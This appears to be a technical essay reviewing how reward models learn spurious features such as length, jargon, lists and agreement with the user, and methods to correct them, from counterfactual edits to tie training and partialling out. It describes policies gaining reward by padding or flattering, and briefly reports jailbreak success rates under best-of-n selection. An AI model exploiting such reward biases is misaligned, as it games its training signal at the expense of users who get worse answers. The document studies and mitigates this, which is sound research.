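When a model leaves out accuracy, the weight on length absorbs part of accuracy's effect because the two are correlated. If a coin flip decides which answers get 100 extra words, the added length is independent of accuracy and of every other quality, measured or not. In a large sample, the correlation between added length and accuracy is then zero, and so is the omitted variable bias. The answers' original lengths still correlate with accuracy, so the developer should estimate the effect of length from the coin flip, not from total length.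 If the two answers also differ in accuracy, the logistic shrinkage remains, but it cannot make a true effect of zero look nonzero.

Randomization can cover several features at once. If separate coin flips decide whether each answer has headings, extra length and hedging, differences in these features are uncorrelated on average, and every pair carries information about all three. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also recommend randomly assigning pairs to raters to prevent the confounding by users' aims described earlier.

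*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* gives an example of how much isolating a feature can change the measured preference for it. In a sample of the training data behind several reward models, the answer with jargon won 54.4% of the comparisons in which only one answer had any. When the researchers rewrote answers to vary the jargon while trying to keep everything else fixed, people preferred the version with more jargon only about 21% of the time. Jargon probably accompanied better answers in the original data, but the two sets of labels also came from different raters, which may explain part of the gap.

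Random assignment does not help if the raters themselves like the spurious feature. If they add 0.5 to the reward for every 100 words, an answer padded by 100 words wins 62% of comparisons with its original, and the fitted weight on length is still 0.5 per 100 words.

Mixing the new pairs with the old ones can also leave some of the bias. In the earlier example, the model without accuracy as a feature had a length weight of 0.84. Adding one padded pair for every ordinary pair only lowers that weight to about 0.37, because length still predicts accuracy in the ordinary pairs. A language model that can recognize accuracy from the text should do better, because the padded pairs make length a less useful substitute for accuracy.

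### From a chosen feature to a labelled pair

The eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue of S shows which listed features are hardest to separate, so the developer can start with those. A person or a language model then rewrites an answer to change one of these features.

Next, the developer measures every listed feature in both versions and discards pairs in which another feature also changed. Rewriting can introduce unintended changes, such as corrected typos or a more formal tone. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reduces this problem in its tests by rewriting twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it. The researchers compare the two rewrites because both contain similar unintended changes.

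The label can come from raters, from a rule or from the edit itself. For example, if an edit introduces a verified error into a correct solution, the original should be labeled as preferred. Raters are the right source when the developer wants to know how people respond to a feature, and a rule is better when the developer already knows that people respond to it wrongly.

Finally, the developer mixes the new pairs with the old. Researchers often keep only the new pairs on which an existing reward model disagrees with the label, because training on the others changes the model little. This filter also raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose 5% of the new labels are wrong, and the existing model confidently agrees with 80% of the correct labels but none of the wrong ones. After filtering, 21% of the remaining labels are wrong. The developer should therefore check labels after filtering, not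 before.

### Answers borrowed from other prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), an early method, avoids rewriting by combining each prompt with answers from two other randomly chosen prompts. An answer written for the prompt beats any answer written for a different one, and two answers written for other prompts count as a tie. Each original comparison yields 14 new ones, of which eight are wins for a relevant answer and six are ties. The length of a borrowed answer has no systematic connection with its relevance, so these pairs separate length from relevance.

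The researchers started with 700,000 comparisons and had 2.4 million after adding and filtering new ones. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. They then trained policies on each reward model's choices. The policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, and its answers became about 29% shorter. Without the ties, the win rate was 51.7%, so nearly all the improvement came from the pairs with one relevant answer.

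In another test, Liu and colleagues added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred answers in the training data. The reward model trained with borrowed answers was less likely than the ordinary one to select answers with this phrase.

They prove that ordinary training cannot always separate a real signal from an artifact, using the case where the two are perfectly correlated. Their claim that the combined dataset removes any effect of artifacts on preferences is too strong, because the dataset still includes the original comparisons, and raters who like long answers influenced those labels.

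Using the ties also assumes that what the model learns from irrelevant answers carries over to relevant ones. A linear model that learns to ignore length in two irrelevant answers must ignore it everywhere, but a neural network can ignore it there and still reward it in relevant answers. Irrelevance is also much easier to detect than a subtle error, which may be part of why accuracy on the benchmark's reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that accuracy fell because artifacts such as length matter less in maths and code.

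### Making one quality better or worse

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, edit answers to change the qualities that should matter. For each prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash lists five causal features, such as accuracy and completeness. It then rewrites rejected answers to improve one feature at a time and preferred answers to worsen one. Each improved answer is labeled better than its original, and each worsened answer is labeled worse. Because the rewritten answer is preferred in one kind of pair and rejected in the other, traces of rewriting don't predict the label, at least before filtering.

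These edits can change spurious features too, so the researchers add neutral pairs. They take two answers to the same prompt, which may include edited ones, place them under an unrelated prompt, and label them a tie. This is meant to teach the model to ignore whatever else the edits changed, without the researchers having to identify it. Filtering reduced the data from about 21 times the size of the original dataset of 60,000 comparisons to about 3.5 times.

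Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in the first version of the paper, also prove a theorem about the edits to causal features. It assumes that:

- every feature takes one of two values, 1 or −1;
- the true reward depends only on causal features and products of two of them, with few non-zero weights;
- each edit flips exactly one causal feature, and this never changes a spurious one;
- the learner observes exact differences in true reward, not choices, and picks the weights with the smallest sum of absolute values that fit them.

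The error in the weights is then at most a constant times

R·(4/k + √(8·log(k + ℓ) / m)),

where k is the number of causal features, ℓ the number of spurious ones, m the number of edited pairs, and R the total size of the true weights outside a small group of the largest. The number of spurious features enters only through a logarithm, which would make it practical to have a great many of them.

The assumptions limit what this means in practice. In the idealized pairs, spurious features never change, so the data contain no direct information about the weights on those features. The method sets those weights to zero because it prefers small weights. The bound guarantees exact recovery only if the reward has fewer than k/80 non-zero weights, so with five causal features, every weight would have to be zero.

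The proof also has a gap because it treats S for the edited pairs as close to the identity matrix. Each edit flips only one of k features, so the diagonal entry for a causal feature is 4/k instead of 1, and the correlations can still be large after rescaling. For example, if every answer has some spurious feature, the product of that feature and a causal one always changes exactly as the causal feature does, so no number of these edits can separate the product from the causal feature. The version published at ICLR in 2026 omits the proof and leaves formal guarantees to future work.

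The experiments are stronger evidence. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for reward models based on Gemma-2-9B-IT. A pairwise model reads both answers together and predicts which one will be chosen, while a Bradley-Terry model scores each answer separately.

| Test | Original data only | With borrowed answers (RRM) | With causal edits and neutral pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs from the training source, pairwise | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.0 |
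| RewardBench, pairwise | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| RewardBench, Bradley-Terry | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| RewardBench after edits meant to preserve meaning, pairwise | 60.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |
| Correct answer at least 100 tokens shorter, pairwise | 63.5 | 67.7 | 83.2 |

Accuracy fell slightly on pairs from the training source but rose everywhere else, so choosing a method by its score on the ordinary test set would have meant choosing the wrong one. The last row alone could reflect a new preference for short answers, but overall accuracy also rose, so that preference probably doesn't explain the whole gain. On the benchmark's difficult chat questions, the Bradley-Terry version scored 65.8% and RRM scored 69.2%.

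When the researchers used the pairwise models to choose between two answers to harmful prompts, the share of successful attacks was about 32–33% with either the causal edits or the original data. When they chose among 32 answers, the share rose to 39.4% with the causal edits and 42.1% with the original data. The edits therefore reduced the increase in successful attacks from stronger selection but did not eliminate it.

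Neutral pairs had mixed effects. Causal edits alone raised RewardBench accuracy by 3.5 points over RRM, and adding neutral pairs with unrelated prompts raised the gain to 5.4 points. But on the edited version of the benchmark, the same neutral pairs reduced the gain from 9.2 to 8.1 points. The largest gain there, 12.5 points, came from neutral pairs made by having a language model rewrite the rejected answer to match the preferred one's quality while keeping the rejected answer's style.

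### Adding a flaw to the rejected answer

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* covers five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. The researchers made 100 test pairs for each feature, collected three human judgements per pair, and compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models.

On these pairs, having more of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with being chosen by people and +0.36 with being chosen by the reward model. The models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. The gap was also large for jargon, where the models chose the version with more of it 47.5% of the time and people 20.9%. For lists, however, the models' rate of 89.5% was close to the human rate. Raters seem to like lists, since in the training sample, when only one of the two answers had a list, that answer won 65.5%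 of the time.

To correct the models, the researchers took comparisons in which neither answer had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original label. They fine-tuned each model on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, adding 250 examples from ordinary conversations in two cases. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | Change in how often models chose the version with more of it | Change in disagreement with people |
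|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Agreement with the user | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. But agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. For length, the models' overall rate moved closer to the human rate, but there is little evidence that the models agreed with people on more individual pairs.

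The researchers attribute the increased disagreement on two features, lists and agreement with the user, to overcorrection, which the design makes likely. The two answers in each training pair differ in quality as well as in the added feature, and the feature is always in the losing answer, so the model learns to penalize it rather than ignore it. A penalty is appropriate for jargon, which people disliked in the tests, but not for lists. A developer who wants the feature to have zero weight could add it to a randomly chosen answer in each pair and keep the original label.

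### When a rewrite changes too much

It is hard to change only one feature of a text. To test length, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* instructs a model to make an answer longer and "change *nothing* else". But in the paper's example, the longer answer about exercise also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, which adds advice and jargon. In another example, the vague answer looks like a list of headings and the specific one is ordinary prose, so the models' apparent preference for vagueness may partly be a preference for lists.

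Such side effects make edited pairs less informative. Suppose half the data are the original pairs with differences of (1, 1), and the other half come from edits meant to change accuracy alone. If the edits really add s units of length for each unit of accuracy, the determinant of S is

(1 − s)² / 4.

With clean edits, s is 0 and the determinant is 0.25. If every improvement in accuracy adds 80 words, s is 0.8 and the determinant is 0.01. The variance of the length weight is then 25 times as large, so the developer needs 25 times as many comparisons for the same precision. At 100 added words, the edited pairs provide no new information. Combining different edits can help, since making an answer more concise usually shortens it, while making it more accurate often lengthens it.

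Rewriting can also leave traces that become a spurious feature. In the training pairs from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, GPT-4o rewrote every rejected answer and none of the preferred ones. A reward model could lower its loss by penalizing GPT-4o's style instead of the intended flaw. Rewriting the preferred answers too, without adding the flaw, would remove most of this difference.

Labels from a language model add another risk, especially if the same model lists the features, makes the edits and checks them. If it mistakes a longer explanation for a more accurate one, each supposed improvement in accuracy trains the reward model to score longer responses higher. For a question about the causes of global warming, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* lists format as a causal feature. That may be reasonable because the user asked for a table, but the same choice on another prompt would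 reward purely decorative formatting. When the researchers deliberately edited emoji, length, formatting, fluency and active or passive voice instead of causal features, accuracy on RewardBench was much lower.

The reward model can still outperform the model that supplied its data. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 85.0% on RewardBench when used directly as a judge, while the reward model trained on its edits scored 87.9%. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B-IT, the figures were 83.0% and 85.2%. The reward model therefore did more than copy the judge's choices, but the two could still share biases that average accuracy doesn't reveal, so people should check a random sample of the edits and labels for them.

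### Edited pairs or more ordinary ones

The value of an edited pair depends on how strongly the features are correlated in the existing data. The table shows how many ordinary comparisons provide as much information about the length weight as one clean padded pair, when raters put a weight of 2 on accuracy and no weight on anything else.

| Correlation between accuracy and length | Ordinary comparisons equal to one padded pair |
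|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 3.7 |
| 0.9 | 12.5 |
| 0.99 | 120 |

Even when length and accuracy are uncorrelated, a padded pair gives more information about length than an ordinary pair, because there is no difference in accuracy to dominate the rater's choice. At a correlation of 0.99, a developer with 4,000 comparisons could reduce the standard error on length to 0.05 by adding either about 1,570 padded pairs or about 187,000 ordinary ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* paid most of its raters $1 per judgement. At that price, labelling would cost about $1,570 for the padded pairs and $187,000 for the ordinary ones.

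Language models make editing much cheaper. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that generating 600,000 responses cost about $120, compared with $300 for training the RRM reward model. To match the cost of their edits, they also trained RRM with more data. Its accuracy on RewardBench was 82.5% with the original data, 82.8% with 25% more, and 82.6% with 50% more. The model trained on edited pairs reached 87.9%, and 86.0% with a third less data.

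This comparison does not isolate the benefit of pairs that differ in one feature, because the edited pairs also contain information from Gemini that the original comparisons lack. It also counts only computing costs, and checking edits by hand costs more. If the features in a developer's data already vary separately, better labels may help more than new edits.

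## Collecting pairs of equal quality

Tie training, proposed by Moya and colleagues, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt that are equally good but differ in other respects, such as length or tone. Unlike edited pairs, these pairs don't need someone to say which answer is better. The developer either picks the "preferred" answer by coin flip or enters the pair twice, once with each answer as the winner. The developer then adds these ties to the ordinary comparisons and trains with the same loss function.

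### Why random labels help

Suppose the reward model scores the longer answer in a tie m higher than the shorter one. With both labels entered, the pair adds

log(1 + e^(−m)) + log(1 + e^m)

to the loss, which is smallest at m = 0. At m = 1, the label favouring the longer answer pushes the gap up with a strength of 1 − σ(1) = 0.27, while the opposite label pushes it down with a strength of σ(1) = 0.73. The gap therefore shrinks until it reaches zero, where the two pushes cancel.

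If the reward is linear, a tie means that w·Δ = 0, which confines the weights to a plane. A strict preference means only that w·Δ > 0, which rules out half the space. Under Bradley-Terry, many noisy choices on similar pairs would also determine w·Δ, because it can be estimated from how often each answer wins. But if the better answer wins every time, as in the hotel experiment, more labels on the same pairs give only the same inequality.

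Ideal ties also add variation only where it is needed. Their causal features are equal, so Δ = (0, δ), and random labels make the average of δ zero. The difference matrix for the ties is

[0, 0; 0, T],

where T is the average of δ². If plain logistic regression on the ordinary comparisons already gives the spurious feature a weight of zero, that solution also fits every tie, so adding ties does not move the population optimum.

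### An example with a fixed penalty

Ties are more useful when the training procedure keeps a spurious weight. In the earlier regression example, the two features had unit variances and a correlation of 0.9, the true weights were (1, 0), and a fixed penalty of 1 produced weights of (0.37, 0.28). Suppose ties now make up 25% of the data and have a spurious variance of 5. The difference matrix becomes

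0.75·[1, 0.9; 0.9, 1] + 0.25·[0, 0; 0, 5] = [0.75, 0.675; 0.675, 2].

Adding the penalty to the diagonal and solving gives

[1.75, 0.675; 0.675, 3]·w = 0.75·(1, 0.9), so w = (0.37, 0.14).

The spurious weight halves while the causal weight hardly changes. The table shows the result for other shares of ties.

| Share of ties | Causal weight | Spurious weight | Spurious weight divided by causal weight |
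|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| 25% | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

Too many ties lower the causal weight too, because fewer pairs carry information about quality while the penalty stays the same.

Ties can also restore identification. With a correlation of 1 and no penalty, the ordinary comparisons determine only the sum of the two weights. If they make up a share a of the data, the determinant of the mixed difference matrix is

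a·(a + (1 − a)·T) − a² = a(1 − a)·T,

which is positive for any share of ties above zero and below one. The ordinary pairs require the weights to add up to 1, the ties require the spurious weight to be 0, and the only solution is (1, 0).

The padded pairs in the previous section also supplied the missing information, but it came from the raters' choices. Here it comes from the developer's judgement that the two answers are equally good, so ties can reduce a bias that all the raters share. If raters add 0.5 for each unit of length, and length varies separately from accuracy, a reward model fitted to their choices on padded pairs will learn that same weight of 0.5. In the linear approximation, if 25% of the pairs were ties and their length differences had a variance of 5, the fitted weight would fall to about 0.19.

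### The shrinkage formula and its condition

Moya and colleagues derive a general bound for the linearized loss. Suppose the spurious features all have variance V in the ordinary comparisons and T in the ties, and are uncorrelated with each other in both. Then

size of spurious weights with ties / size without ties ≤ aV / (aV + (1 − a)T).

With 25% ties, V = 1 and T = 5, the bound is 0.375. The weight in the penalty example fell only to 0.50 of its former size because the formula does not include a fixed penalty. In simulations of linear models without a penalty, the measured reduction matched the formula with up to 50% ties.

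The result depends on a stability condition. In the linearized solution, the spurious weights are proportional to a driving term, which combines mean bias and correlation leakage, divided by the variation in the spurious features. Ties increase that variation, but they also change the driving term, and the condition requires that it not grow. With one causal and one spurious feature of unit variance, the driving term changes from

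(μ_s − r·μ_c) / (1 − r²) to (μ_s − r·μ_c) / (1 − r²·a/(a + (1 − a)T)).

The second denominator is larger, so the condition holds automatically. The same is true with any number of causal features, as long as there is only one spurious feature.

With two spurious features, the condition can fail. Suppose accuracy, length and headings each have unit variance. Headings correlate at 0.9 with accuracy and 0.35 with length, while accuracy and length are uncorrelated. Without ties, the fitted weights are 1 on accuracy, 0.3 on length and 0 on headings. Adding 25% ties that differ only in length, with a variance of 5, changes the weights to 0.59, 0.05 and 0.46. The ties reduce the weight on length, and the model uses headings instead to predict the raters' choices. If the ties vary length and headings independently, each with a variance of 5, the weights are 0.97, 0.11 and 0.04. A developer who makes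 ties for one suspected feature should therefore also vary the features correlated with it.

### Tests on a neural network and on hotel choices

In the neural-network simulation described earlier, accuracy with the spurious correlation reversed stayed at about 25% no matter how many ordinary pairs were added. Moya and colleagues made ties by keeping an answer's causal features and reversing the sign of its spurious ones. When ties made up 25% of the data, accuracy on the reversed set rose to about 70%, and accuracy on the ordinary set did not fall. The ties had little effect in small datasets, and Thornley and colleagues report that the jump to 70% came at about 32,000 pairs. The model still relied somewhat on the spurious features. Its accuracy was about 45 percentage points higher when they favoured the better answer than when they favoured the worse one, down from 70 points.

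The hotel experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. The researchers added ties to 5,000 ordinary pairs until ties made up 30% of the total. Each tie paired two hotels of nearly equal quality. In "informative" ties, one hotel, chosen at random, had the most favourable spurious attributes, such as a new building and a large lobby, and the other had the least favourable. In "uninformative" ties, these attributes were correlated with quality as usual, so they differed little between the two hotels. The table gives accuracy on test sets that kept, removed or reversed the spurious correlation.

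| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| Informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Informative ties were clearly better when the correlation was reversed. When it was removed, the two kinds of tie differed by only one point, which is within the error of a test on 2,000 pairs.

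A small leftover weight on the spurious differences can explain why the model with informative ties did better on the reversed set than on the set with no correlation. In the reversed set, these differences are roughly proportional to the difference in quality, so a small weight on them rarely changes which hotel scores higher. With the correlation removed, a large spurious difference can accompany a tiny difference in quality and outweigh it. The drop from 92% to 83% is therefore probably a better guide to the remaining fault than the 87%.

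Adding ties also increased training from 625 updates to about 890, and stopping too soon may have caused some of the spurious weight in this experiment. Extra updates can't explain why informative ties worked better than uninformative ones, because both runs used the same number of pairs. They are also unlikely to explain the results of a second test, which varied the share of ties. Making ties 10% of the data added only about 70 updates but raised accuracy on the reversed set by 11.4 points. Accuracy reached 86.4% when half the data were ties.

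All these tests used synthetic data, in which the researchers could calculate quality and control the spurious features. Moya and colleagues leave tests on natural preference data and larger models to future work.

### Where to find ties

Developers may already have suitable pairs. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note that the Llama 3 team discarded pairs of similar quality before DPO. Thornley and colleagues suggest letting annotators mark two answers as about equally good and keeping those pairs. They also suggest asking a language model to change an answer in many ways without changing its quality, then having people or another model check the result. Srivastava and colleagues warn that even a paraphrase can accidentally change an answer's quality, which is why the check matters.

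Thornley and colleagues consider it an important advantage that nobody has to name the spurious features. If the ties differ in a feature, training shrinks its weight, even if the developer has never thought of it. But ties found in existing data may differ too little in such features to help much. In the penalty example, accuracy and length have a correlation of 0.9, so pairs of equal accuracy have a length variance of only 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If 25% of the data are ties like these, the weights change from (0.37, 0.28) to (0.33, 0.25), and the ratio between them stays at 0.76. To lower the ratio, the ties must differ in length by more than equally accurate answers normally do.

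Small differences in quality within tied pairs do little harm if they are unrelated to the spurious differences. Labeling these pairs at random acts as a penalty of (1 − a)τ²/a on the causal weights, where a is the share of ordinary pairs and τ² is the variance of the causal differences in the ties. With 25% ties and τ² = 0.1, the penalty is 0.033, which lowers a causal weight of 1 by about 3% when the features are uncorrelated. If the ties differed in quality as much as ordinary pairs do (τ² = 1), the weight would fall by 25%.

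Results on real texts are less encouraging. Chen and colleagues added near-ties to DPO training for translation and summarization. They gave each tie one fixed winner, which was either the translation with the slightly higher automatic score or the summary that the dataset already marked as preferred. At almost every distance from the reference model, the resulting policies performed worse than those trained without ties. They also stayed closer to the reference model, as expected in theory, because the ideal DPO policy leaves the relative probability of two tied answers unchanged. The experiment did not measure reliance on spurious features or directly test the proposal by Moya and colleagues, who warn against labelling ties in one direction. But it suggests that ties can make a policy worse in ways that accuracy on hotel pairs would not reveal.

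Chen and colleagues avoided the loss in performance by treating a tie as a third outcome. In one version, each answer wins with probability σ(d − c), where d is its reward advantage over the other and c is a threshold, and otherwise the two tie. With c = log 3, two equally good answers tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. Training on recorded ties still pushes d towards zero, but a recorded win now pushes the winner's d up harder than before, with a strength of 0.75 instead of 0.5 when d is zero. This may help preserve what the model learns from clear preferences.

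### Who decides that two answers are equal

Tie training weakens the correlation in the dataset, from 0.9 to 0.55 in the example with 25% ties. A critic could say that this is all it does, and that anyone who knew the true quality of the answers could do the same. The developer doesn't need to know which features are spurious, but does need someone who can recognize when answers are equally good.

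That person may be swayed by appearances. Suppose a judge gives accuracy a weight of 2 and adds 0.5 for every 100 words. To this judge, a correct answer and a wrong one that is 400 words longer look equally good. Their feature difference is (1, −4), so random labels on the pair require

w_accuracy = 4 × w_length,

which is exactly the judge's own bias. Adding such false ties to sound comparisons can even create a fault. In a linear regression where accuracy and length vary separately and the true weights are (1, 0), 25% false ties with a length variance of 5 change the weights to (0.96, 0.15).

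Tie training therefore can't correct an error that the person judging the ties also makes. It can still help if that person is more careful than the people who labelled the ordinary comparisons. In the earlier example of careful and hurried raters, training on pairs that the careful raters consider equal moves the ratio of length to accuracy towards 0.05, whereas the hurried raters' ratio was 0.25. A developer with a limited budget for careful judgement could spend it on finding ties and leave the ordinary comparisons to cheaper raters.

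The judge's taste matters less in some tasks. Two programs that pass the same thorough tests, or two correct solutions to a maths problem, are close to equal in correctness, although one may be clearer. The neutral pairs described earlier, which put two answers under an unrelated prompt, also need little judgement, but they help only if what the reward model learns from them carries over to relevant answers.

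### Slight and opposed preferences

Thornley and colleagues give several reasons to record a tie between nearly equal answers instead of asking the judge which is slightly better. Even when the judge is right, the better answer tends to have more of the spurious feature. If that feature is length, and differences in length and quality are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, the better answer is longer in 98% of pairs whose quality differs by one standard deviation. It is longer in 58% of pairs whose quality differs by a tenth of that. If a coin flip chose the preferred answer, it would be the longer one 50% of the time. The information that a preference adds about quality also approaches zero as the difference in quality does.

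Choosing between nearly equal answers also takes more work, and a biased judge is most likely to go wrong on these pairs. If two answers are equally accurate but one is 200 words longer, a rater who adds 0.5 to an answer's score per 100 words would choose the longer one 73% of the time. Labeling ties at random keeps this bias out of them, as long as the judge was right that the answers were equal.

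A developer could instead collect opposed preferences, where the better answer has less of the spurious feature, such as a short correct answer paired with a long wrong one. Training on these pairs teaches the reward model about quality as well as length, and each label pushes harder against the spurious weight than a label on an equal-quality pair does. Suppose length raises the longer answer's score by m. If we ignore the effect of quality on the score, the average push against the length weight is as follows.

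| Score gap due to length | One opposed preference | Tie entered both ways | Tie with one random label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.45 |

Thornley and colleagues argue that training on ties works nearly as well as training on opposed preferences when the spurious weight is large. The table supports this when each tie is entered both ways, but that takes two training records per tie. Per record, a tie provides at most about half as much push on the spurious weight as an opposed preference.

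Opposed preferences have two main drawbacks. The developer must be able to name and measure the spurious feature, and training on them can overcorrect. Ties stop changing the spurious weight once it reaches zero, but opposed preferences keep pushing it and can make the model penalize length. This risk is greatest when the developer always labels the better answer as the winner. If the labels are instead raters' actual choices, including their occasional mistakes, and those choices follow Bradley-Terry on accuracy alone, a plain logistic fit still gives length a weight of zero.

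## Adjusting for a known bias and certifying the result

A developer who can't collect new pairs can still correct a finished reward model for a known bias, usually by subtracting the biasing feature's contribution from the score. The hard parts are choosing how much to subtract and then showing that the corrected score trains a better policy.

### Partialling out

In a linear regression of an outcome y on length L and accuracy A, the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem gives the coefficient on length in two steps. The first step predicts length from accuracy and keeps the remainder:

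L̃ = L − k·A, where k = average(A·L) / average(A²).

The second step regresses y on that remainder:

w_L = average(L̃·y) / average(L̃²).

The result equals the coefficient on length in the full regression, because L̃ contains only the variation in length that accuracy does not predict. Econometricians call this partialling out. In the earlier example, where length and accuracy have unit variances and a correlation of 0.6, suppose y = 2·A. Regressing y on length alone gives a coefficient of 1.2, all of it omitted variable bias. Partialling out accuracy gives k = 0.6 and an average L̃·y of 2 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 2 = 0, so the coefficient on length is zero.

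To correct a reward model, the developer sets y to the difference between the model's scores for two answers. The coefficient w_L then measures how much the score rises with length when accuracy stays the same, and the corrected score is the original score minus w_L times length. The developer needs to measure accuracy only for the sample used to estimate w_L, because the correction itself requires only a word count.

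The relation between length and other qualities may not be linear. Double machine learning handles this by fitting two flexible models, one that predicts length from the other features and one that predicts the outcome from them, and then regressing the outcome errors on the length errors. The main condition is that the product of the two models' errors must shrink faster than one over the square root of the sample size (Fokoué, 2026, *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*), so each model can be fairly inaccurate. But as in ordinary regression, the measured features must include every quality that affects both length and the outcome.

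### Penalties, probes and style controls

The most common correction is a length penalty, where the developer guesses a value for λ and subtracts λ times the length from every score. Partialling out estimates λ instead.

Fein and colleagues instead remove a feature from inside the reward model. They take pairs of correct maths solutions, one concise and one wordy, and record the model's final internal representation h of each. The average for the wordy solutions minus the average for the concise ones, scaled to a unit vector, gives a direction p. The corrected model replaces h with

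h − α·(p·h)·p,

where α = 1 removes the direction completely. If the last layer is linear with weights u, this subtracts α·(u·p)·(p·h) from the score, so it amounts to a penalty on p·h, the network's internal measure of wordiness. Both solutions in each pair are correct, so the direction should mostly reflect length and not accuracy. Removing it lowered average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

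Public leaderboards adjust the evaluation and leave the models alone. Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models, ranks the models with a Bradley-Terry regression. Its style control adds differences in length and formatting to that regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = strength of model A − strength of model B + γ·(style difference).

The strengths then estimate how the models would rank if their answers had the same style. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that controlling for length substantially reorders the ranking. But the control can be incomplete. On AlpacaEval, an automated leaderboard with a similar adjustment, one model's adjusted win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the answer length it was told to write changed.

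### Removing too much

Removing length from the scores also discards the evidence that length gives about accuracy, and how much is lost depends on the method. In the earlier example, where true accuracy made up half the variance of a noisy accuracy measure, the reward model gave that measure a weight of 0.63 and length a weight of 0.59. The table compares two ways of removing length from that model's scores.

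| Score | Pairs in which the more accurate answer scores higher | Effect of one unit of padding on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 79% | +0.59 |
| Length coefficient subtracted, with true accuracy partialled out | 75% | 0 |
| Made uncorrelated with length | 67% | −0.38 |

Subtracting the coefficient stops the policy from gaining by padding but lowers accuracy by four percentage points. Making the score uncorrelated with length lowers accuracy by 12 points and trains the policy to write short answers. Accurate answers are longer in this example, so a sound score should correlate with length. A developer who regresses the scores on length alone and subtracts the fitted values gets the results in the bottom row.

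One reward model that Fein and colleagues tested shows why the correlation between score and length is a poor target. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.27 with length on RewardBench 2, yet it penalized correct answers for being wordy in the controlled maths test. Forcing the correlation to zero would have made that fault worse. Removing the length direction raised the correlation slightly, to 0.31.

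Balancing the training data by length can also overcorrect. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which balancing reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to random guessing. Bu and colleagues measured a drop of only 3.2 points with the same method and dataset, so how much accuracy falls depends heavily on the details of training.

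The strength of a correction matters as well as its target. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. They measured how well the top-scoring label tracked whether the model could pick out the correct answer. They then removed the directions for stated confidence at different strengths, and the table gives the rank correlation at each strength.

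| Reward model | No removal | Half strength | Full strength | One and a half times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for one model and cut it by more than half for the other two, whose preference for confident answers evidently contained more information. The researchers found no useful setting for agreement with the user. Removing that direction made the models less likely to favour a user's wrong answer, but it also made them less likely to favour a correct one or had other drawbacks.

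### Instrumental variables

Partialling out works only for qualities that the developer has measured. Econometricians often deal with unmeasured ones by finding an instrumental variable, and the standard example is the demand for a product. A shop's records may show higher coffee sales in weeks when the price is high, because both rise when more people want coffee. A frost in a distant growing region raises the price without changing how much the shop's customers want coffee. If the price averages $1 more after a frost and weekly sales average 100 bags fewer, each extra dollar reduces sales by about 100 bags. The general formula is

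effect of price on sales = Cov(Z, sales) / Cov(Z, price),

where the instrument Z records whether a frost occurred. A valid instrument must change the price, have no connection with other causes of demand, and affect sales only through the price.

To estimate the effect of length on raters' choices, a developer would need something that affects those choices only by changing the answer's length. Raters read the whole answer, so almost anything that changes its length also changes something else they can see. For example, a developer might tell a language model to "be thorough" on a random half of its answers. If this adds 100 words and raises average accuracy by 0.2, raters who put a weight of 2 on accuracy and none on length will value the thorough answers 0.4 more. The estimated effect of length from the formula would then be 0.4 per 100 words, when the true effect is zero. If the instruction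 added only 10 words, the same gain in accuracy would produce an estimate of 4 per 100 words.

Fokoué proposes randomly assigned response templates, which constrain an answer's format but not its content, as an instrument for estimating how quality affects preference. The proposal is untested, and such an instrument should change quality without changing surface features, but a template changes surface features and leaves quality largely unchanged.

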